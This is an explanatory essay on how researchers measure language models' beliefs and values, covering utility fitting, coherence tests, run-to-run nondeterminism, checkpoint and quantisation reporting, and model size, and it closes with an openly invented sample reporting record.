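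A researcher has to work out a model's beliefs and values together, because a choice depends on both. A model that chooses a lie over the truth may value kindness more than honesty. It may also put honesty first but treat this lie as too small to matter, or it may pick whatever it predicts the user wants to hear. One answer fits all three explanations, so the researcher has to vary the stakes, the facts and the user's apparent wishes, and see which explanation predicts the new answers. Greedy forced choices are good at showing changes in the answers, but an interpretation of the model as a whole also has to fit its advice, refusals and free text.

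Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also point out that a model's behaviour is little more than text. That argument has weakened since 2024 because models now carry out long tasks with software tools, but the problem of rewards remains.

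### A state inside the model

A representational account requires an internal state that carries the content of the belief and helps to drive the output. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict text can't have such states. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal of a process doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still track the truth in many areas as a means to that end. They leave open whether current models have anything similar, and propose four standards for deciding, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

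| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth on questions where the model should know the answer | It differs between "Paris is the capital of France" and a false sentence |
| Coherence | Rephrased sentences and logical combinations give matching results | "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" count as equally true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | It works for sentences about cities and about plants |
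| Use | The state affects the output in the way a belief should | Reversing it makes the model's answers worse |

To look for such states, researchers train probes, which are small separate models that use a language model's internal activations to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested probes that reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected some property that went along with truth in the original sentences.

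These standards are for beliefs about facts. The accuracy standard has no obvious equivalent for white lies, because questions about whether to tell one have no answer key. The other three are easier to apply to values. A state that represented how much weight the model gives honesty should respond the same way when a dilemma is reworded, work for medical dilemmas as well as for those about friends, and change the model's choices when a researcher alters it.

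Wu and colleagues tried an alteration of this kind on three models. They calculated how training had changed each model's activations on the 12 test items about immediate thoughts, then added that change to the original model. At best, this reproduced 30 to 60 per cent of the shift in choices on the other kinds of question. This is evidence that the models use such beliefs when they answer, but only for beliefs about the self that the researchers had trained into them.

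When researchers alter a model's internal state, they can use its greedy answer as the outcome measure. If the answer changes from "A" to "B", the state affects the choice. If the answer stays "A", that is much weaker evidence that the state has no effect. The same is true when a researcher changes the prompt.

### Many characters in one model

The accounts so far assume that there is one believer to describe, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues questioned in 2023. As Röttger and colleagues summarise the argument, a chatbot is a role-player, and the model behind it can express many characters. If so, the model may have no single set of values to ask about.

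On this view, a greedy answer shows only what is most probable given the characters that the prompt makes likely. If characters who would tell the lie account for 60 per cent of the probability and characters who wouldn't account for the rest, greedy decoding returns the lie every time. Sampling the answer repeatedly would show the 60/40 split. To find out whether the same characters also differ on other questions, a researcher would have to sample whole conversations instead of separate answers, since each conversation might settle on one character.

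Röttger and colleagues think the models they tested fall somewhere between a single stable persona and an unlimited number of characters, because rewording reversed the answers to some propositions but not others. A model could therefore have something like a settled position on one issue but not another, although some answers may have reversed only because the options were nearly tied.

### The argument from coherence

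Another approach is to test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. If its answers to thousands of comparisons between unrelated outcomes form a single ranking, one system of values may have produced them. *Utility Engineering*, discussed earlier, makes this argument at length.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to respond with only "A" or "B". They presented the options in both orders and ran most prompts ten times at T = 1, so they could estimate the probability of each choice. They couldn't test all 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm that favored pairs where the preference looked close and outcomes with few comparisons so far.

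The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a normal distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose that receiving a horse has a mean of 1.0, receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The probability of choosing the horse is then Φ(0.6/√1.0) = Φ(0.6), or about 0.73.

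The fit improved with the size and ability of the model. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triads were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triads, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions or changed the option labels.

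These results make it unlikely that models answer at random, but consistency alone doesn't show what a ranking is about. A program that always chose the option with fewer letters would never produce a cycle, and its answers would fit a utility function perfectly. Translation and relabelling would expose such a crude rule, but not a model that ranks outcomes by how pleasant they sound or by what most people would prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass a coherence test for belief.

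*Utility Engineering* also reports that linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the activations that each outcome's description produced. In the largest models, the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain information about the ranking. To show that the models use this information when they choose, the researchers would also have had to alter the activations and observe a change in the choices.

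### What 0s and 1s do to a utility scale

Greedy decoding would have removed much of what the Thurstonian model needs. Add a third outcome, receiving ten dollars, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5:

| Comparison | Difference in means | Probability of the first option | Greedy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or kayak | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Kayak or ten dollars | 0.4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Horse or ten dollars | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1 |

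A researcher who knows the variances can calculate the distances from the probabilities, because Φ(z) = 0.73 only when z is about 0.6. The three 1s in the greedy record fix the order of the outcomes, but means of 100, 99 and 0 would fit them just as well as 1.0, 0.4 and 0. In fact, the fit always improves as the means move further apart, because the predicted probabilities get closer to 1, so there is no best set of values. Any finite distances that the software returns come from its settings, such as the point at which it stops. Swapping the options helps only a little, by adding a record of 0.5 for pairs with a position lock.

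Researchers can count cycles in a model's preferences with greedy answers, and *Utility Engineering* measured the accuracy of its fitted utilities by checking only which option each model favoured. But a claim that a model prefers the horse to the kayak by 1.5 times as much as it prefers the kayak to ten dollars (0.6/0.4) requires the probabilities, which greedy answers don't provide.

At temperature zero, the log odds become infinite and the relative distances between options disappear. *Utility Engineering* reports in an appendix that the fitted means of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated at more than 0.99 across temperature settings, but this doesn't show that the distances remain at zero. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every log odds, which stretches the whole scale and hardly affects a correlation, because a correlation doesn't depend on the unit.

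Greedy answers can show how far apart a model's utilities are if the questions contain quantities. A researcher could offer a choice between the kayak for certain and a gamble that gives the horse with probability p and ten dollars otherwise. With the means above, the gamble's expected utility is p × 1.0, so a model that maximises expected utility would switch to the gamble when p passes 0.4. A series of these questions would place the kayak 40 per cent of the way from the ten dollars to the horse, without any sampling. This method assumes that the model maximises expected utility. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models came closer to doing so, but it did not find that they did so exactly.

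### When one option gets better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use a more demanding test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took outcomes from the same collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each to form seven-tier "ladders". In an example from their instructions, a generator improves from poor quality to excellent. They kept 100 ladders whose order GPT-5.5 confirmed in repeated checks.

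They compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair at temperature zero, half in each order. Each ladder and statement gave a curve of seven win rates. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one tier to the next. Isotonic R² measures how closely a smoothly ordered curve fits the actual one, with 1 as a perfect fit. The results for some of the 16 configurations were:

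| Configuration | Chose the better of two tiers | Curves that never fell | Isotonic R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 0.893 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 0.914 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 0.880 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 0.853 |
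| GLM-4.5 base | – | 10.1% | 0.964 |
| Average of all 16 | 97.3% | 59.5% | 0.932 |

When two tiers of a ladder competed directly, GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the better one 99 per cent of the time. But against statements from outside the ladder, it often chose a better tier less readily than a worse one. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, whereas *Utility Engineering* would predict that coherence rises with scale. Reasoning improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered that of GLM-4.5's hybrid version from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

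A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that the test is very strict, because one small dip in a curve's six steps is enough to fail it. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that only about one step in 12 went the wrong way (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). The average isotonic R² of 0.932 suggests that the curves were mostly well ordered. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a ladder's tiers helped predict choices held back from the fit. Their predictions ranked a chosen trial above an unchosen one 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the tiers.

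The reply is stronger because the models were run at temperature zero. Suppose a model prefers four successive tiers to some statement with probabilities of 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.53. The only drop is 0.02, but greedy decoding records the choices as 0, 1, 0 and 1. Ajayi and colleagues describe the models' choices as decisive because the win rates were near 0 or 1, but greedy decoding produces such win rates even from near-ties. Their data therefore can't show how many of the reversals reflect large changes in probability.

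However, the randomness in the Thurstonian formula doesn't explain the reversals. The formula gives x a probability above 0.5 whenever x has the higher mean. So, leaving letter preferences aside, a model that fitted the formula exactly would choose the outcome with the higher mean under greedy decoding, and none of its curves would fall if the means rose with the tiers. The reversals are therefore departures from a fixed scale of utilities, even if many are small.

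The pass rates are also a poor way to rank the models. A flat curve passes, so a model that prefers the outside statement to all seven tiers looks coherent, and Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. The pass rate may understate the coherence of GLM-4.5 base, whose isotonic R² was among the highest. The researchers scored it from its log-probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip fails the test. They also acknowledge that some neighbouring tiers may have been too similar for any model to tell apart.

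Both sets of results fit a model with a rough order of preference that becomes unreliable between close alternatives. They don't support the claim that the model applies one precise set of values everywhere, especially since Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates between outcomes also depended on the writing task. Repeating the ladder test with sampling at T = 1 would show whether most of the reversals happen at near-ties.

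### Local and global claims

Röttger and colleagues recommend the local claims described earlier because every change they made to their own test affected the results. They also write of values "manifested in" models rather than values that models "have", to avoid encouraging readers to think of a model as a person. They add that consistent results across a large and varied set of tests would support broader claims but could not guarantee how a model will behave elsewhere.

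The main objection to making only local claims is that companies deliberately train default positions into their models. A company that trains its assistant not to take sides on abortion is trying to make a general claim about that assistant true. Röttger and colleagues agree that such training makes tests for a model's defaults meaningful in principle, and they expect more thorough training to make future models more stable.

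An experiment in *Utility Engineering* partly supports this objection. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles from US census data. On comparisons outside the training data, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Training can therefore create a preference that extends well beyond the examples. But in open-ended questions, the model named its highest-utility option only 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the training. Researchers can use a developer's intention to decide which general claim to test, but the intention doesn't show that the training worked everywhere.

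A general claim is easier to test if it specifies a range of situations and a rate, such as "This assistant stays neutral on abortion in at least 99 per cent of ordinary writing requests." The claim has good support if a researcher draws 299 requests at random from a large collection and finds no exceptions, by the same calculation as for rare answers. The result applies to requests like those in the collection, not to requests from a user who is trying to provoke an opinion.

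The evidence that a claim about the white lie needs grows with the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What one greedy forced answer contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "This checkpoint picks A under this prompt" | The recorded answer, the full prompt and the settings, with a repeat run if the model is hosted | Nearly everything |
| "This checkpoint favours the lie in this dilemma" | Both orders of the options, several wordings, probabilities or repeated samples, and a version with a neutral option | One cell of the design |
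| "This checkpoint tends to put kindness above honesty when it advises people about friends" | Many varied dilemmas, free-text advice with checked labels, and correct predictions for new cases | One item among many |
| "This model values kindness above honesty" | The same tendency across tasks, roles and stakes, including cases where kindness has a cost; on a representational account, also an internal state that changes the choices when a researcher alters it | Very little, except as a reason to look further |

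## Why must the exact checkpoint and parameter count be reported?

Even the modest claim that "this checkpoint picks A under this prompt" depends on which weights produced the answer and whether they would produce it again. A hosted model at temperature zero can answer the same prompt differently on the same afternoon, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw and should, in theory, always give the same answer.

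### Why temperature zero can give two answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The many additions a model performs to compute each logit produce rounding errors in the same way, though the errors are much smaller than in this example.

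A server usually batches several users' requests together, and common software orders the additions in its calculations differently for different batch sizes. The logits for an unchanged prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) credit Thinking Machines Lab with tracing differences at temperature zero to this cause in 2025. They also cite a 2024 study in which Berk Atil and colleagues documented unstable answers at supposedly deterministic settings.

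On the white-lie item, "A" leads "B" by 0.30 in log odds, so an error of 0.01 can't change the greedy answer. If the probabilities were 0.401 and 0.400, the lead would be only 0.0025, and the same error could reverse it. The risk grows when the model reasons before it answers, because a near-tie can occur at any of hundreds of tokens, and one changed token can change all the text after it.

A model can repeat its answers exactly under controlled conditions. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 15 downloaded model files on 15 coding tasks each, using greedy decoding. A second computer with the same type of graphics card, the same software and the same task order reproduced all 225 answers byte for byte.

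Changing the software can change a model's output even if the weights stay the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the code for attention, one part of the model's calculation, and the text changed for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one checkpoint's accuracy on a maths test varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running models. Part of that gap came from the programs' default settings, which a researcher can correct.

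### How often identical requests disagree

Zhu and Zhang wanted to use qwen3.7-plus to judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems. The model ranked ten candidate solutions per request at temperature zero. At least 24 hours later, they sent 100 of the requests again, with exactly the same text. They had decided in advance that 99 per cent of the rankings had to be identical, but only 78 of the 100 were.

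To check whether something had changed overnight, they then sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days and compared the runs in pairs. The median agreement was 0.805 for runs on the same day and 0.800 for runs on different days, so waiting a day made almost no difference. Five more days of testing gave 0.815 and 0.810.

Zhu and Zhang also tried other providers and ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result for any batch size.

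| Model and conditions | Share of identical rankings |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.879 |
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | 0.850 |
| Alibaba, qwen3.7-plus | 0.775 |
| Mistral, mistral-small-2603 | 0.740 |
| Own server, no other requests | 0.987 |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 0.893 |

The figures for the four providers are medians for runs on the same day. The figures for the researchers' own server leave out badly formed rankings, and counting these as disagreements lowers them to 0.928 and 0.830. Load raised the server's rate of disagreement from 1.3 to 10.8 per cent, which brought it back into the range of the hosted models. This shows that load can cause that much instability but, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge, not that it did so on the providers' servers.

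These figures overstate the problem for most forced-choice tests. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and a ranking counts as different if even one pair is reversed. In the 100 repeated requests, the judge ranked the same candidate first 95 times and kept 98.6 per cent of all pairs in the same order. Zhu and Zhang also say that their task was a worst case, because many of the candidates were too similar for the judge to separate. A choice between two options should be much more stable when one has a clear margin over the other.

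An earlier part of their project was closer to a forced choice. The judge answered "A" or "B" to indicate whether a solution was correct, and the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters. They did this with each letter standing for "correct" and averaged the results. When they repeated 136 of these measurements, the median change in probability was 0.007, but 5 per cent of the changes were larger than 0.08. Such changes could easily reverse an answer with a probability of 0.51 but would seldom reverse one with a probability of 0.575. Evenly balanced items may vary more than this, since some of the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and could not move far in one direction.

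Small chances of a reversal also add up over a questionnaire. If each of the 62 answers on the Political Compass Test had a 98.6 per cent chance of repeating, independently of the others, all 62 would repeat only about 42 per cent of the time. The overall score would probably move very little, but a researcher who counts individual contradictions could mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt. Researchers can check for this noise cheaply. Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated requests cost about 0.30 yuan.

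Some hosted models don't let researchers choose the temperature, so a researcher can't request greedy decoding. One provider that Zhu and Zhang tested rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. The researcher then has to report the setting that applied and estimate the probabilities from repeated samples.

Settings can also fail without an error message. In one of Zhu and Zhang's test runs, the instruction to turn off reasoning never reached the server. All 100 replies hit the token limit, and none contained a valid ranking. Verma shows that raising the token limit from eight to 1,024 increased Qwen3-8B's score on a maths test from 0.08 per cent to 93.18 per cent.

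### What a model's name identifies

A family name such as "Llama 3" covers many checkpoints. The provider can redirect an alias such as "gpt-4.1" to another version. A snapshot such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" is a dated version with a fixed identifier. A weights hash is a short code computed from the model's files. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and only someone who has the files can compute it.

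Zhu and Zhang divide these into three levels of identification:

| Level | What the researcher identifies | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | How the service behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot fixed by the provider | The weights stayed the same, but the answers may still vary |
| L2 | The weights hash, software version and type of hardware, with software designed to give the same result for any batch size | Repeats should agree closely, if the researcher has checked this under realistic load |

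Many careful researchers stop at L1, which protects against changes to the weights but not changes in how the provider runs them. Zhu and Zhang quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation about "minor differences in observable behavior" under a fixed identifier. In their repeat test, about a fifth of the Qwen model's rankings changed even though the model had a dated name.

Some providers return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced it. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, Mistral and Qwen returned none. OpenAI returned 19 fingerprints in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (0.854) than replies with different ones (0.884). DeepSeek returned one detailed fingerprint throughout, but its rankings still agreed 0.879 of the time. Fingerprints are worth recording because a change may later help explain a difference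 between runs, but a constant fingerprint doesn't show that two runs are comparable.

The model name in the reply is more useful, because a researcher who saves it for each reply can see whether an alias such as "gpt-4.1" moved to a new version during the experiment. When Zhu and Zhang requested that alias, every reply contained the dated name "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14".

### Changed and retired versions

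*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) describes an experiment in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had language models label the same texts repeatedly over several months. The hosted models' results varied more between runs than those of human coders, while a locally installed Llama model's results varied less. The comparison is slightly uneven because it set several models against a single pool of coders. It still supports using open weights, which researchers can save and run again after a provider withdraws a hosted version.

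Timoneda and Vallejo Vera distinguish replicability from robustness. A result is replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again, and robust if a different model produces similar results from the same data. Röttger and colleagues' Political Compass scores for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 can be replicated only on that version. If a newer model gives different scores, the original measurement may still have been correct. Once OpenAI withdraws the old version, nobody outside the company can tell whether the original study contained an error or the models really differ.

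When a model's output varies, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose comparing distributions of results instead of expecting identical output. If two researchers each get "A" in about 95 of 100 runs on the white-lie item, they have replicated the result, even though some runs differ.

Published names can be ambiguous even for open models. In his comparison of greedy and sampled survey answers, Libovický calls one model "Mistral 2" in the introduction and results but "Mistral v0.1 7B Instruct" in the list of models. Both names may refer to one checkpoint, or "Mistral 2" may mean version 0.2, which also has 7 billion parameters. The two versions behave differently, since only version 0.1 complied fully with every forced-choice instruction in tests by Röttger and colleagues. Libovický's most striking result, in which greedy answers were far from the American average and sampled answers were very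 close to it, comes from this model.

Older studies often leave out the decoding settings too. Of the 12 Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, eight didn't report these settings. Six of those eight very likely used a temperature above zero and ran each prompt only once, so their published positions may be single random draws.

### Quantised copies

Researchers usually release models with 16 bits per weight, but people who run a model on their own computer often download a quantised copy, which typically uses between two and eight. Rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the logits, so a quantised copy can give a different greedy answer from the original. Verma therefore defines a checkpoint as the exact model object under test, including its revision and any quantisation.

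Patodiya tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them, all low-bit copies of models with no more than 4 billion parameters, solved at most six of 164 coding tasks. Less heavily quantised copies of the same models worked.

Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and the results matched the published weights exactly, so the files weren't corrupted. The problem was that the quantisation method had rounded the weights without first checking which mattered most. Adding that check, known as calibration, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113 at three levels of quantisation. Two files with the same model name, parameter count and bit level can therefore differ in whether they work.

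The useless copies still produced text at normal speed, and their failure was obvious only because the coding tasks had right answers. A values questionnaire has no right answers, and first-token scoring would extract a letter from such a copy for every question. A researcher could then publish a complete political profile without noticing that the model was broken. Patodiya tested only coding, so the effect of milder quantisation on answers about values remains open.

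An open model run on someone else's server raises the same difficulty, since the host may have quantised it. Researchers have developed tests for such changes, but Patodiya cites an audit study that found output-based checks unreliable. The hash of the public weights identifies the model the host advertises, which may not be the one that answered.

### Does size change the answers?

Models with the same name but different parameter counts can behave very differently in a forced-choice test. Röttger and colleagues found that, when the prompt didn't tell the models to choose, Llama 2 7B picked an option for only 6.5 per cent of the propositions and Llama 2 13B for 45.2 per cent. The 70B model fell between them, so the rate didn't rise steadily with size. The claim that "Llama 2 usually declines to take sides" would describe the 7B model much better than the 13B model.

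Huang and colleagues compared sizes more directly in their study of airports as travel destinations. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where m is the average of p and q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Between Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the prompt, for instance by describing a different traveller or season, produced divergences of only 0.13 to 0.33. Two sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Differences between sizes were milder in the Qwen and Mistral families, and the main findings also held under greedy decoding.

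Here too, the results didn't change steadily with model size. Over 20 runs for trips from Indianapolis, the 8B model named 100 different destinations, the 70B model 32 and the 405B model 54. The 70B model was Llama 3.3, a release with no 405B version, so some of the divergence could come from differences in training rather than size. The study also tested travel preferences, not moral values. It is good evidence that swapping one Llama model for another can affect answers more than rewording the prompt, but not that a larger model would hold a different view of white lies.

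Much of the other evidence on model size, including the coherence tests described earlier, is about how consistent a model is rather than which side it takes, and the results are mixed.

### Separating size from training

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, provide a useful comparison because their models include different sizes from one release and different training at one size. They asked each model the same general-knowledge questions ten times and counted how often it gave the same answer at least nine times. They sampled the answers instead of using greedy decoding:

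| Model | Consistent at T = 0.3 | Consistent at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B, base | 24% | 3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 78% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 53% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% |

The two Granite base models belong to the same release, so the difference between them at T = 0.3 (24 and 63 per cent) is fairly good evidence that size has an effect. Instruction tuning also made a large difference at the same size, raising Llama 3 8B from 11 to 50 per cent at T = 1. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B differ in both size and release, so either could explain the gap between them.

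Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem in small models. But they tested only three medium-sized models, and their questions had right answers, which more capable models are more likely to give. A large model that almost always gives the same answer to a factual question could still split its answers almost evenly on a moral dilemma.

To attribute a difference in measured values to size, a researcher needs several sizes from one release, with training as similar as possible and the same quantisation. The pattern should then appear in a second model family. To study the effect of a new version, the researcher should hold size constant, as with Mistral 7B versions 0.1 and 0.2. Comparing "a small model" from one company with "a large model" from another can't separate the effect of size from that of version.

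Parameter counts can be ambiguous because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has about 47 billion weights in total but uses about 13 billion for any one token. The report should give both numbers.

### When the developer doesn't disclose the size

Many companies don't publish the parameter counts of their hosted models. In that case, the report should say "undisclosed" and give the model's exact identifier, the test dates, the access path and the reasoning setting. Won and colleagues do most of this in their study of position lock. They give identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-8", state that their short names don't refer to later models in the same family, and report which client and reasoning setting produced each result. The access path matters because Opus was locked onto one answer letter on more dilemmas through the subscription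 client than through the raw API.

An estimated parameter count from a news report or a rumour is worse than a blank, because a later researcher might copy it into a table and use it to calculate how values change with size, without knowing it was a guess. Names such as "Mini" and "Nano" indicate an order within one company's range, but they don't give a count, and models in the range may also differ in training. Researchers can instead compare hosted models by ability, using a public measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Mahajan and colleagues did.

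### What current guidelines require

None of the recent guidelines was written specifically for tests of values, but several apply to them.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025, last revised June 2026), contains eight guidelines, including reporting model versions and configurations, documenting the prompts and the system around the model, and using an open model as a baseline. They cite a check of 85 software-engineering papers to show why this is necessary. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

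Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends repeating a test until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Researchers should then report the system's average performance, how much it varies between runs and how precisely they have estimated both.

| Guidelines | Intended field | Identifying the model | Dealing with variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltes and colleagues | Software engineering | Report versions, configurations and customisations, and add an open model | Save records of the interactions and discuss limitations |
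| Ortin | Software engineering | Report the model's configuration | Repeat runs and give confidence intervals |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Political and social science | Prefer open models and share any trained ones | Compare distributions of results |
| Zhu and Zhang | Preregistered evaluations | State the level of identification and the model names in the replies | Measure agreement between repeats before setting a threshold |

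Zhu and Zhang's list is the most detailed on hosted models. It has 24 items, and a researcher who can't complete one should write "unmeasured" instead of leaving it out. The list doesn't include the parameter count, although a reader could look it up using a weights hash. Their rules also forbid repeating a request until the answers agree. Researchers should fix the number of repeats in advance and keep every reply, since discarding answers that disagree would make any model look stable.

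### A sample record

The record below applies these recommendations to two invented runs of the white-lie item. The model names are real, but the dates, hash and results are made up.

| Field | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Qwen3-8B | gpt-4.1 |
| Exact version | Weights hash 3f9a…c21e | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in all 40 replies |
| Parameter count | 8 billion | Undisclosed |
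| Quantisation | None, 16-bit weights | Undisclosed |
| Access path | Own server, vLLM 0.11.0 in batch-invariant mode | OpenAI's raw API |
| System prompt | None | None added |
| Reasoning | Turned off, and no reply contained any | Not a reasoning model |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, limit of 5 tokens | Temperature 0, limit of 5 tokens |
| Hardware | One RTX 4090, driver version not recorded | Undisclosed |
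| Dates | 2 September 2026 | 2 and 9 September 2026 |
| System fingerprint | Not applicable | 3 different values |
| Prompt | Full text in the appendix, one template, both orders of the options | Same |
| Answers, A = "yes" | "A" in 20 of 20 | "A" in 19 of 20 |
| Answers, A = "no" | "A" in 20 of 20 | "B" in 20 of 20 |
| Invalid replies | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Log odds of "A" over "B" | 0.30, and 0.41 with the options swapped | Not collected |
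| Level of identification | L2 | L1 |

The open model always answered "A" in both orders, so its answers don't support a claim about lying. The closed model favoured the lie in both orders, but its one different reply shows that its answer can vary. Twenty identical replies don't rule out occasional changes either.

Anyone with the open model's files can check the hash and rerun the test in ten years, on similar hardware and with the same version of vLLM, but the closed model's result can be checked only while OpenAI offers the snapshot.
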